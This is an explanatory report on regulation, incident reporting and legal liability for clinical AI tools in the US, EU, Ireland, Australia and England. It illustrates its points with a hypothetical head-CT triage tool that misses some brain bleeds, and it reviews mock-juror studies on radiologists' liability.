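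The FDA is considering a related idea for generative AI. In a discussion paper, it asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before a product's launch in return for closer monitoring afterwards, such as repeated testing and clinician review of sample outputs. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, notes that the monitoring may require new legal powers and that the FDA has been reluctant to make this trade in the past. The trade would be risky if monitoring depended on today's reporting system, which misses many errors. The FDA also asks how manufacturers can detect and respond to changes in AI models they obtain from other companies.

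The FDA's discussion paper on generative AI medical devices drew more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports weighing a product's independence against the consequences of an error, but warns that a badly designed framework could delay patients' access to useful tools and discourage investment. The discussion paper is not draft guidance and creates no duties. Covington expects formal policy to take months or years, because the FDA published its first discussion paper on AI devices in 2019, an action plan in 2021 and key guidance only years later.

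## Reporting to national bodies in the European Union and Australia

Hospitals in the European Union and Australia are due to take on wider duties over AI errors in 2028. In the EU, manufacturers are currently the main parties required to report harm from medical devices. The AI Act also requires hospitals to monitor high-risk tools, suspend dangerous ones and report serious incidents, but these rules do not yet apply. Australian hospitals have had to report some device incidents since March 2026, but the requirement initially covers only the riskiest devices, which probably excludes the hypothetical head CT tool.

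### Device incidents in the EU

The EU's Medical Device Regulation requires manufacturers to report serious incidents to national device regulators. The definition of a serious incident and the time limits of 2, 10 or 15 days closely match those in Great Britain. A manufacturer that is unsure whether an incident is reportable must still report it.

The regulation requires member states to encourage and enable health professionals, users and patients to report incidents, but it does not itself require hospitals to report. Some countries, including France and Germany, have made reporting compulsory. The regulator must pass these reports to the manufacturer without delay. The manufacturer must then file its own report or explain in writing why the incident is not serious, and the regulator can reject that explanation.

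### What the AI Act adds

Article 26 of the AI Act will require hospitals to assign human oversight to each high-risk system and monitor it according to its instructions. If a hospital comes to think that a tool presents a risk even when staff use it as instructed, it will have to suspend the tool and, without undue delay, inform the manufacturer or distributor and the authority that enforces the Act.

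"Risk" here has a technical meaning: the potential to harm health, safety or fundamental rights beyond what is reasonable and acceptable for the tool's purpose. The one bleed a week that the head CT tool is expected to miss would not meet that test, but four a week might. A hospital with a safety case can judge this faster than one without, because it has already written down how many misses it considers acceptable. The article does not mention partial suspension, so a hospital that wanted to keep using a tool for adults after it failed on children would have to argue that the remaining use no longer presents the risk.

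A hospital that identifies a serious incident must immediately inform the manufacturer, and then the importer or distributor and the authorities. If it cannot reach the manufacturer, it takes on the manufacturer's reporting duty under Article 73. This is another reason to insist on a manufacturer contact who can be reached at night.

Article 73 of the EU AI Act gives the manufacturer 15 days to report a serious incident to the authorities, or 10 if someone has died. Where applicable, the time runs from the day the hospital became aware of the incident, so a hospital that waits a week to tell the manufacturer could use up nearly half of the 15 days.

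The AI Act's definition of a serious incident covers death or serious harm to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. For medical devices, Article 73 limits reports under the Act to breaches of fundamental rights, so manufacturers report a patient's injury only to the device regulator instead of under both laws. If the head CT tool missed far more bleeds in one ethnic group than in others, the manufacturer might have to report that under the AI Act as possible discrimination. Only monitoring could reveal such a pattern, because a single missed bleed would not show it.

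Article 26 does not repeat the exception, so it is unclear whether a hospital must still tell the AI authorities about an injury that the manufacturer need not report to them. The safest course is to tell the manufacturer at once in every case and ask the national authority in advance what else it expects.

### When the AI Act's duties start

The original Act would have applied the high-risk rules to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2027. The rules now start on 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by EU safety law, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' summary, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). Arthur Cox's *Medtech Regulatory and Compliance* confirms that this date applies to most AI medical devices. The European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law adopted on 8 July, attributes unexpected difficulty with compliance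 to delays in technical standards and in setting up national authorities.

An earlier date, 2 December 2027, applies to the sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III. These include emergency patient triage systems, so software that ranks patients as they arrive in an emergency department might have to comply eight months sooner. The later date is a better fit for the head CT tool because it ranks scans for radiologists, but a hospital should ask the manufacturer which date it is working to.

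The postponement covers the chapter that contains Article 26. Article 73 is in a different chapter, but it applies only to high-risk systems, and the rule that makes medical devices high-risk is also postponed. Manufacturers therefore seem to have no Article 73 duties for these devices before August 2028.

Some tools may stay outside the rules for longer. Cuatrecasas explains that a manufacturer that has lawfully sold at least one unit of a model before the start date can keep selling it without new obligations, as long as the design does not change significantly. The Act sets a separate deadline for systems meant for public authorities, which may include some public hospitals. Two hospitals could use similar tools in 2029 but have different legal duties because only one of the manufacturers had redesigned its product. A hospital can avoid this problem by applying the same monitoring and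 suspension rules to both kinds of tool.

### The proposal to change the Act for medical devices

These duties may never apply in their present form to medical devices. In December 2025 the European Commission issued its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), which would revise device law and move medical devices from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's Annex I. Only a few of the Act's articles apply directly to products in Section B, and these do not include Articles 26 and 73.

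Gleiss Lutz's *Healthcare and Life Sciences* reports that the Parliament and Council moved only machinery in the 2026 amendment and did not make that change. They also let the Commission limit particular AI Act requirements where product law already gives equivalent protection. The revision of device law is a separate bill and is still under negotiation. In June, the Council of the EU's *Regulation to simplify rules on medical and in vitro diagnostic devices* (2026) recorded that several member states supported limiting how the Act applies to devices, while some wanted to add AI requirements to device law. The Parliament aims to vote on its position in early 2027.

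Supporters want a single set of rules for AI devices, which would spare manufacturers overlapping requirements. The German Medical Association (2026) raises concerns about legal uncertainty and patient safety. It wants the legislators to drop the move or write the Act's high-risk requirements and Article 26 into device law. The second option seems a fair compromise. Device law already covers much of what the Act requires of manufacturers but contains few rules for hospitals, so the main loss to patients would be the hospital's duty to suspend a dangerous tool. According to Gleiss Lutz, the Commission would have to take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it made further device rules, but that is weaker than keeping the hospital's duty in the law itself.

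### Ireland's guidance

Ireland's health care standards body, the Health Information and Quality Authority (HIQA), has published final national guidance on AI for all health and social care services. O'Shea (2026), in *HIQA publishes first national guidance on AI in healthcare*, reported its publication on 30 July, after a public consultation on a draft. HIQA describes accountability as the foundation for safe use of AI and calls for clear lines of accountability within each service. The guidance promotes good practice and does not create new legal duties.

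The January consultation version of HIQA's *Draft National Guidance for the Responsible and Safe Use of AI* (2026) makes managers accountable for decisions to use and monitor a tool, and staff accountable for how they interpret its output. Clinicians remain responsible for their clinical decisions. Under the draft, staff must be able to override an output, and should stop using a tool that is not working as intended and escalate their concerns. The service should keep a list of authorised tools and an audit trail for tracing each output.

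In the draft's hypothetical case, hospital radiologists use AI to sharpen MRI images. Each week they compare a small sample with the originals, and the department reviews the results every month. If the tool fails, the radiologists tell the clinical director, who takes the problem to the clinical governance committee. The committee may suspend the tool, have affected scans reviewed, and notify patients and regulators.

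That process is sensible for a slow decline in image quality, but nobody in the case has the power to suspend the tool for everyone before the committee acts. Once Article 26 applies, a hospital that waited for the next scheduled committee meeting could struggle to show that it had acted without undue delay.

For device incidents, Irish hospitals deal with the Health Products Regulatory Authority (HPRA), which runs the national system for reporting serious ones. As of January, the government had named both the HPRA and the Health Service Executive (HSE), which runs public health services, among 15 authorities to enforce the AI Act, but had not decided how to divide the work. Depending on the division, the HSE could end up overseeing AI tools in its own hospitals. A bill to set up the national structures for the Act passed the Seanad, the upper house of parliament, on 15 July.

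### Compulsory hospital reports in Australia

Australia's device regulator, the Therapeutic Goods Administration (TGA), used to get almost all its reports from companies. In the year to June 2024, manufacturers and sponsors (the companies that supply devices in Australia) sent 92.4% of them. A Senate inquiry into transvaginal mesh implants had already found that safety signals could be missed because only companies had to report.

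Public, private and day hospitals have had to report since 21 March 2026. General practices and residential aged care homes do not, as Williams, McKie and Cass (2026), in *New mandatory medical device reporting*, note. The TGA is introducing the duty in stages:

- from March 2026, deaths, serious injuries and serious deterioration associated with Class III devices and the highest-risk laboratory tests
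- from April 2028, the same events with Class IIa and IIb devices and more laboratory tests, along with near misses
- from April 2030, treatment that a hospital gives for serious harm from a device, even if another hospital used the device

The hospital's chief executive must report a death or serious deterioration within ten days. The limit for near misses and treatment will be 45 days. Suspicion is enough to require a report, even if the hospital has not finished an investigation or proved that the device was the cause. Each unreported incident can bring a civil penalty. According to QIP, an accreditation agency, accreditors now check that hospitals have suitable reporting systems.

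The first stage has little effect on AI, since software that informs a radiologist's diagnosis will often be in Class IIa or IIb. The second could have a large effect. An event counts as a near miss if it involved the device and might lead to death or serious injury if it happened again. Read literally, this covers all of the head CT tool's 50 or so missed bleeds a year, including those that a radiologist happened to find within minutes. Reporting them would add little work for the hospital, which would have about four cases a month and can send them in one batch. With such reports from many hospitals, the TGA could see a rise in missed bleeds that no single hospital would notice. This is a reason to report even expected misses, although a manufacturer might object that they are not worth reporting.

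Hospitals must give the TGA the date, a description of the incident and the device, and the manufacturer and model if known. The software version is not required, which may limit what the TGA can learn, so staff should add it to the description. The TGA also defines "use" as use for the intended purpose by a suitably qualified person. This definition might exclude errors made when staff relied on a tool intended for adults to read a child's scan, although these errors can be just as harmful.

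Compulsory reports go into a database that the TGA searches for trends, but its staff do not review them individually. The TGA does review each report made through IRIS, the older voluntary scheme, and shares it with the sponsor. An IRIS report sent in time also satisfies the legal duty to report. IRIS is therefore the better route for an unusual AI fault. The TGA strongly encourages hospitals to tell the sponsor as well, but telling the sponsor does not replace the report to the regulator.

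### State rules

Public hospitals may not have to send device reports to the TGA themselves. In New South Wales, staff enter the event in the state's incident system and a state agency passes it on to the TGA, according to a Foresight Newsletter (2026) notice. A report to the state health department also meets the national reporting duty, but the hospital must keep evidence that it reported on time.

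Victoria has some of the most detailed rules for approving AI tools, but hospitals there report harm to patients through a separate process. The Victorian Department of Health requires them to report sentinel events to Safer Care Victoria, the state's safety agency. A sentinel event is a serious, unexpected incident that causes death, permanent harm, or severe temporary harm requiring life-sustaining intervention, and that does not result from the natural course of the illness. Hospitals do not have to report events that cause no serious harm, or risks that have not yet affected anyone, but they must have their own process for reviewing such events and can ask Safer Care Victoria for help.

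Hospitals must report significant IT incidents to the state much sooner, telling the department's incident team within an hour even if the incident happened at an outside supplier. The state could therefore learn the same night of a network failure that stopped the head CT tool, but might never learn of a working tool that kept missing thin bleeds. The shorter deadline is understandable because an outage may spread to other hospitals within hours, but a faulty update to an AI tool can spread that quickly too.

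### The missed bleed in Ireland and Victoria

Suppose the 71-year-old patient who waited 83 minutes was in an Irish hospital. The named lead reports the case to the HPRA on Tuesday afternoon, and the HPRA informs the manufacturer, which already knows from the hospital's call at 11:00. The manufacturer has until the Wednesday 15 days later to report, or the Friday 10 days later if her deterioration was serious and unanticipated. It could argue that the case isn't reportable because the tool's instructions disclose that it misses some cases, but it should report if there is any doubt.

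If the same thing happened after August 2028 and the AI Act applied unchanged, the hospital would also have to consider suspending the tool. One missed bleed in a week is within the rate allowed in its safety case, so the tool could stay in use. The hospital would tell the manufacturer immediately, but the manufacturer would not have to file a second report under the AI Act, because the case involves harm to health rather than a breach of fundamental rights.

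If the case happened in a Victorian hospital and the tool were registered in Class IIb, the chief executive would currently have no legal duty to report it to the TGA. From April 2028, a report would be due by the Friday of the following week if the patient's drowsiness counted as serious deterioration, which seems likely because a bleed in the head threatens life. The case is not a sentinel event unless the delay caused permanent harm or made life-sustaining treatment necessary, so for now the hospital can meet all these duties without telling any outside body. The lead should still send an IRIS report, because the TGA and the sponsor can act on details such as the tool's weakness with thin bleeds against the skull.

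The table compares the main duties in the two systems.

| Law or body | Who must act | Trigger | Deadline | When it applies to a tool like this one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU device law | Manufacturer reports to the national device regulator | Serious incident | 2, 10 or 15 days | Now |
| EU AI Act, Article 26 | Hospital suspends the tool and informs the manufacturer or distributor and the authority | Reason to think that the tool presents an unacceptable risk | Without undue delay | August 2028, unless the law changes |
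| EU AI Act, Article 26 | Hospital informs the manufacturer, then the importer or distributor and the authorities | Serious incident; unclear how far the limit for medical devices applies | Immediately | August 2028, unless the law changes |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Manufacturer reports to the national authority | For medical devices, only a breach of fundamental rights | Normally 15 days | August 2028, unless the law changes |
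| TGA | Sponsor | Public health threat, serious harm, or an event that could cause serious harm if repeated | 48 hours, 10 days or 30 days | Now |
| TGA | Hospital's chief executive | Death, serious injury or serious deterioration | 10 days | April 2028 |
| TGA | Hospital's chief executive | Near miss | 45 days | April 2028 |
| Safer Care Victoria | Hospital | Sentinel event | Set by the agency | Now |

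## Legal liability when an AI result is followed or overridden

A patient harmed by a missed or late diagnosis can claim compensation, whether or not the hospital reported the error to a national body. In England and the United States, most such claims rest on negligence. The patient must prove that the defendant owed them a duty of care, fell below the standard the law requires, and caused harm by doing so. A wrong AI result does not by itself prove negligence.

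### The four possible outcomes

The invented head CT tool can be right or wrong about a scan, and the radiologist can follow its result or override it.

| | Radiologist follows the result | Radiologist overrides the result |
|---|---|---|
| AI right | The tool flags a bleed and the radiologist reports it. The diagnosis harms nobody, so there is normally no claim. | The tool flags a small bleed and the radiologist takes it for calcification. The claim depends on whether a competent radiologist could reasonably have rejected the flag. |
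| AI wrong | The tool does not flag a bleed and the radiologist reports a normal scan. The claim depends on whether the radiologist should have seen the bleed anyway. | The tool flags calcification and the radiologist reports no bleeding. The diagnosis harms nobody, so there is normally no claim. |

A court judges a clinician's decision by what the clinician knew or should have known at the time, so a reasonable decision is a defence whether the clinician followed a wrong AI result or overrode a correct one. But after a mistaken override, the patient's lawyer can produce a stored result showing that the hospital had the right answer and rejected it. A radiologist who ignored the result is in a weaker position than one who considered and rejected it, because they have no reasoning to defend.

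### The standard of care in England

English courts use the Bolam test, named after a 1957 case. A clinician is not negligent if a responsible body of professionals in the same field would have acted the same way. The later Bolitho case added that those professionals' opinion must be logically defensible, as Browne Jacobson's *Damned if they do, damned if they don’t* explains.

No English court appears to have applied these tests to a clinical AI tool. The fullest guidance is a legal statement that the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce published on 7 July 2026. *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, by the statement's drafters, Lavy, Munden and colleagues, describes it as covering harms that nobody caused deliberately. A senior judge, Sir Geoffrey Vos, chairs the taskforce, and the Ministry of Justice supports it (Fountain Court Chambers, *Jacob Turner co-authors UK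 Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on AI Harms*, 2026). The statement does not bind the courts (Stevens & Bolton, *UKJT Legal Statement on liability for AI harms*, 2026), but judges may well find it persuasive. Its main conclusion is that existing law can deal with harm from AI without a special regime (Mills & Reeve, *FutureProof*, 2026).

Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) applies the taskforce's statement to clinical claims. A court would hear expert evidence on what a reasonable professional should have done in that task and situation, taking account of any regulatory guidance. Professionals who do not understand a tool well enough, or do not check its output properly, risk being found negligent. In the invented department, a radiologist who relied on the adult tool to rule out a bleed in a child would be hard to defend.

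A clinician can also be negligent for not using AI. The statement's example is a radiologist who does not use a system that is effective at finding tumours, when that choice does not withstand logical analysis. The same reasoning should apply to an override. A radiologist who overrides a result because "the density and position suggest calcification" has given a reason that another radiologist can assess. "I don't trust software" would be difficult to defend if the hospital had tested the tool and found it reliable.

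*AI*, an article in the barristers' magazine *Counsel*, points out that the Bolam and Bolitho tests assume experts can examine the reasoning behind a decision, but nobody may be able to explain why an AI system gave its advice. One answer is that experts can still assess whether it was logical to rely on the tool, given how it had performed on similar patients. Doctors rely on laboratory tests in much the same way. This works for a narrow tool with a known error rate, but less well for a chatbot that gives different advice when a doctor rephrases the question.

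### The trust's own duty to the patient

A patient in England will usually sue the NHS trust, not the radiologist. The trust is vicariously liable for its employees, meaning it is legally responsible for their negligence at work. It cannot be vicariously liable for the software, because AI is not a legal person, as Deka Chambers' *You could be liable for not using AI* (2026) explains.

The trust also owes the patient a non-delegable duty of care, so it remains responsible for negligent work even if it pays somebody else to do it. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) reports that the taskforce expanded its analysis of this duty after consulting on a draft. Clyde & Co thinks a trust is unlikely to escape liability by arguing that its AI tool was defective, and says it must deploy only appropriate tools and train its clinicians.

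The outcome is less clear if the tool is wrong and every person involved was careful. Clyde & Co expects the defendant to argue that there was no breach of duty, in which case the claim fails and the patient has to look to the developer. An article from i-law, a legal publisher, gives a claim directly against the trust a better chance when a third party's AI has interpreted the images. Much depends on whether a court would judge the software's reading as if a radiologist had made it. If it would, the patient could win by showing that a competent radiologist would have seen the bleed. Otherwise, the patient would need to show that someone was careless, perhaps the manager who approved the tool without testing it.

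### Why product liability may not cover software

Patients can also claim under the Consumer Protection Act 1987, which requires them to prove that a defective product harmed them but not that anyone was negligent. However, the Act may not treat software as a product. Mondaq's *Doctors, bots and the buck* reports that Medical Protection, which supports doctors facing claims, calls this a gap in the law. The article adds that the position is not entirely settled. Clyde & Co thinks radiology equipment with embedded AI might qualify as a product but a chatbot might not.

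The invented tool is separate software that reorders the reading list, so it comes under the NHS safety standard DCB0160 but possibly not under the 1987 Act. If the manufacturer built the same algorithm into the scanner, the standard would probably not apply but the Act might. A patient's legal protection after the same missed bleed could therefore depend on where the software runs.

A hospital trust that has compensated a patient can try to recover money from the AI tool's developer under the Civil Liability (Contribution) Act 1978, but only if the developer was also liable for the patient's harm. Otherwise, the trust needs an indemnity in its contract, which is a promise by the supplier to cover such losses.

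The Law Commission is reviewing the definition of a product, though any change could take some time. The EU has already revised its Product Liability Directive to expressly include software and make it easier to prove a defect in technically complex cases. The revised directive covers only products that reach the market after 9 December 2026.

### A claim for the missed bleed

If the hypothetical 71-year-old patient sued the trust over her 83-minute wait, the tool's failure to flag her scan would be weak evidence of negligence, because the safety case expected some misses. Her lawyer would do better to focus on the people and arrangements around the tool.

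The radiologist silenced the alarm at 01:55 while on the telephone about another patient's injuries. Other responsible radiologists might have done the same, which would be a defence under Bolam. Even if silencing the alarm was negligent, the patient on the blood thinner would still have to prove that it harmed her. The doctor gave her the reversal drug 12 minutes after the radiologist opened her scan. If the radiologist had opened it at 01:55, the patient would have received the drug at about 02:07, only three minutes before she became drowsy. It would be difficult to prove that those three minutes would have made the difference.

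The patient's stronger argument is that the trust should have taught the emergency doctor that the tool misses some bleeds. Nobody had told the doctor this, so the doctor did not telephone the radiologist. If a call had led the radiologist to open the scan at 01:20, the patient could have had the drug by 01:32, 38 minutes before she became drowsy. The hospital's own hazard log listed this training as a safety control, so the trust could hardly argue that it was unnecessary.

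She must prove causation on the balance of probabilities, so she would normally lose if experts put the chance that earlier treatment would have prevented the harm at 40%. However, the Legal Statement states that there is "no reason in principle" why courts could not use a more flexible test, which requires only that the negligence materially contributed to the damage. That might help her if the bleed grew throughout the wait and experts could not separate the effect of the negligent delay from the rest.

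### What NHS Resolution advises

NHS Resolution, the NHS claims body, confirms in its guidance on AI that its existing schemes cover clinical care involving AI tools. It expects patients to sue the treating organisation far more often than the developer. The schemes also cover trials with NHS patients and staff who use AI without approval, provided they do so in the course of their employment to care for NHS patients. They do not cover the defence of criminal charges of gross negligence after a wilful departure from the hospital's processes.

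NHS Resolution tells trusts to require suppliers to hold adequate indemnity cover and to agree a clear way of recovering money after a claim. This is particularly important for harm that takes years to appear, which product liability law may not cover. Trusts should also keep records of the tools and versions in use, their permitted uses, monitoring thresholds and staff training. They should tell NHS Resolution early about any potential claim involving avoidable harm from AI.

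It also advises clinicians to document "any reasons for following or overriding AI recommendations". The invented hospital's short override record covers only the reasons for overriding. The tool and a perfectly accurate radiologist would agree on about 180 of the 200 scans each week. Writing a ten-second reason for each of these would take half an hour, and most entries would just be "agree". It would be more useful to store the AI result automatically for every scan and ask for a reason only when the radiologist overrides it or changes their mind because of it. A court might want to know why a radiologist who first saw no bleed then accepted the tool's flag.

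When a clinician uses a chatbot, Clyde & Co recommends recording the prompt, the reason for using the tool, and how the answer applied to the patient. These records can also help the patient's lawyer, but destroying them or failing to keep them is riskier, because a judge may infer that the missing evidence was unfavourable.

### Malpractice and product claims in the United States

American courts also compare a doctor's conduct with that of reasonable colleagues, usually through expert evidence, but each state has its own rules and juries decide many cases. A patient can sue the physician, the hospital, or both. According to Medical Economics' *The new malpractice frontier* (2025), the standard of care may eventually include AI, so failing to use an established tool could count against a doctor.

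A product liability claim usually alleges that the manufacturer designed the product badly or failed to warn of its dangers. State courts disagree about whether software is a product. Manufacturers can also argue that they warned the doctor, who was responsible for passing the warning on. Federal law blocks many claims about devices that passed the FDA's strictest review, but generally not claims about those cleared through the easier 510(k) route, which most AI devices use.

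The best-known case about screening software, *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation, et al*, shows how a manufacturer can avoid a negligence claim. The Alabama Supreme Court's opinion of May 2023, published by Justia, concerns a 29-year-old man whose father had died of a congenital heart defect. In 2015 he went to a clinic that used HeartWise's screening programme of up to 31 tests. HeartWise staff entered his measurements into software that labelled each result "normal" or "abnormal" according to set protocols. The report rated the ultrasound measurements of his heart as normal. He collapsed less than three weeks after the clinic gave him his results, and an autopsy found a congenital thickening of the heart muscle. One of the clinic's doctors testified that nobody had interpreted the ultrasound images before the man died.

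His widow sued HeartWise, the clinic and its two doctors. HeartWise compared its software to an X-ray, a tool whose results doctors interpret. The court upheld the dismissal of the negligence claim against the company, partly because its licence agreement left decisions about care to the clinic. But the court noted that the company was responsible for entering data correctly and for having accurate protocols. The widow had neither alleged nor provided evidence of a failure in either. She had not alleged negligent design either. Her own cardiologist blamed the clinic for putting a 29-year-old man through a programme meant for people in their fifties.

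The court revived a fraud claim against HeartWise over how it had advertised the programme. It also revived the negligence claims against the clinic and doctors, which the lower court had dismissed without considering them properly. It did not make a final decision on anyone's liability. Bettelheim, however, reports only that the developer was not liable because the agreement left final decisions to doctors. The opinion describes fixed screening rules, not machine learning. A patient with evidence that an AI model was badly designed or tested would have a much stronger claim than this widow did.

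### What the American Medical Association wants

In autumn 2026, the American Medical Association (AMA), the largest US physicians' group, set out a framework that gives physicians, developers and health care organisations separate responsibilities. Vaidya (2026) reports in *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* that the AMA argues physicians should not have to protect patients from harm by AI tools whose development and deployment they do not control.

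Bruce (2026), in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*, reports that the framework also targets indemnification clauses in vendors' contracts. A vendor can use such a clause to make its customer pay for claims about the product. English trusts instead want the supplier to indemnify the hospital. A hospital in either country should therefore check who indemnifies whom before it signs.

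In November, according to Bettelheim, the AMA called for state and federal laws to protect physicians when an AI tool they used as intended injures a patient. It wants AI companies to carry adequate liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance. It also wants any hospital, insurer or vendor that requires the use of a particular product to be responsible for harmful errors.

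The proposal on compulsory use is the most convincing, because an organisation that takes away a physician's choice should answer for the consequences. The broader protection for use "as intended" needs limits, because it could cover a radiologist who opens every scan but accepts the AI's answer without looking properly, which is negligent whatever the software did. The case for protecting a physician who could not have discovered the error is stronger. In one of the AMA's examples, a system makes a plausible recommendation from incomplete laboratory results that the doctor cannot check. Patients would also be worse off if a state protected physicians before it was clear that patients could sue the developer.

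### How mock jurors judge radiologists

Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, tested how AI changes the public's view of a missed diagnosis. They asked American adults to read about a lawsuit against a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed (652 participants) or cancer (682). Each participant read one of five versions of the case and judged whether the radiologist had met the duty of care. The table gives the share who sided with the patient, judging that the radiologist had not met that duty.

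| What participants learned about the AI | Brain bleed | Cancer |
|---|---|---|
| The radiologist did not use AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI missed it too | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI missed it too, and 1% of its negative results are wrong | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI found it, but 50% of its positive results are wrong | 48.8% | 73.1% |

When the radiologist rejected a correct AI result, support for the patient was about 17 percentage points higher in the bleed case and 14 points higher in the cancer case than when no AI was used. Agreeing with a wrong AI result gave the radiologist little protection, and the small differences from using no AI could be due to chance. Information about error rates helped the radiologist in the bleed case, but its smaller effect in the cancer case could also be due to chance.

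In an earlier experiment, reported in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) gave 2,000 American adults one of four scenarios in which AI recommended a standard or unusual drug dose and the doctor accepted or rejected the advice. The patient was harmed in every scenario. When AI recommended the standard dose, participants judged doctors more favourably for accepting the advice than for rejecting it. When AI recommended an unusual dose, rejecting the advice and giving standard care brought no similar advantage.

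Both experiments asked individuals to react to short written cases. Real jurors hear experts from both sides, receive instructions from a judge and discuss the case with each other, any of which could weaken these effects. The findings are also weak evidence about verdicts in England, where judges decide clinical negligence claims without a jury, though a judge who knows that the software found the bleed may be just as prone to hindsight bias.

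American hospitals have a practical reason to keep reliable records of their AI tools' error rates. The hypothetical tool flags 28 scans a week, and 19 of them show no bleeding, so 68% of its positive results are wrong. A jury that knew this might judge a radiologist who had rejected a correct flag less harshly.

### Do clinicians become liability sinks?

Lawton, Morgan and Porter (2024) argue that the usual way of using AI in health care risks making clinicians "liability sinks". The AI makes a recommendation, and the clinician combines it with what they know about the patient to make the final decision. The clinician then absorbs liability for the recommendation without enough understanding of, or control over, how the AI reached it. The idea is close to the "moral crumple zone" that Ganesh and colleagues described in radiology, but concerns legal liability more than blame in general.

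Medical Protection wants the law reformed. JMW's *AI in the NHS*, written by a lawyer, calls Medical Protection's fears "misplaced", because clinicians must use their own judgement to verify AI advice and the law has already adapted to other new techniques. JMW is right about advice a clinician can check, such as a mark on a scan. Its argument is weaker when the clinician cannot see the inputs, or when software has already sent an urgent patient to the back of a queue. In that case, the clinician may have nothing to verify until the harm has happened.

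Other parties mostly want someone else to be responsible. American hospitals want developers to do the monitoring, the device makers' group AdvaMed resists broad monitoring duties, and HeartWise's defence shows how a manufacturer can argue that the doctor is responsible. The National Commission sensibly proposes recording in contracts who controls each risk, but a contract between a hospital and a supplier cannot stop a patient from suing the hospital.

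The liability sink argument is strongest in the United States, where patients often sue physicians by name and insurers must report to a national databank any malpractice payment made on a physician's behalf. In an NHS hospital, the patient normally sues the trust and NHS Resolution's scheme pays, so the public bears most of the cost. The radiologist can still face an internal investigation, a complaint to the professional regulator and months of worry. Changing product liability law would help the trust recover its money but would do little to protect the radiologist from these.

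### Does fear of liability make clinicians follow the tool?

Fear of liability could push clinicians to follow an AI result or to override it. Price, Gerke and Cohen argued in JAMA in 2019 that the law encourages doctors to use AI only to confirm what they would have done anyway, because doctors who keep to the standard of care are generally safe from liability. On that account, a fearful doctor rejects unusual AI advice even when it is right. Ridley's *4 steps for physicians to influence AI legal issues* reports that Price, Gerke and Cohen advise physicians to learn when to apply an algorithm and how much confidence to place in it.

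The mock juror results suggest that radiologists have a different incentive, because fear of liability would push them to accept the tool's positive results more than its negative ones. Wrongly overriding a flag adds legal risk, while following a false flag usually leads only to another test. A radiologist who sees a bleed on an unflagged scan has no such reason to defer to the tool, because agreeing with its mistake gives little legal protection.

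Precautionary repeat scans could be expensive. If radiologists in the invented department correctly rejected all 19 false flags each week but recommended a repeat scan for one in four as a precaution, this would lead to about 250 unnecessary scans a year. The override record would not show these scans, so the hospital would have to count them separately.

There is less evidence about what clinicians do in practice. The AMA says that concerns over liability make physicians hesitate to adopt AI, and the Royal College of Radiologists reports similar unease among its members. Yet the AMA's own survey found that 81% of physicians used AI professionally in 2026, up from 38% in 2023 (Pennic, 2026, *AMA Survey*). The survey counts any professional use, including paperwork, so it does not show whether a doctor worried about being sued accepts or rejects a particular AI diagnosis. Researchers could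 test this by giving clinicians the same cases with and without a reminder of legal risk and comparing how often they override right and wrong results.
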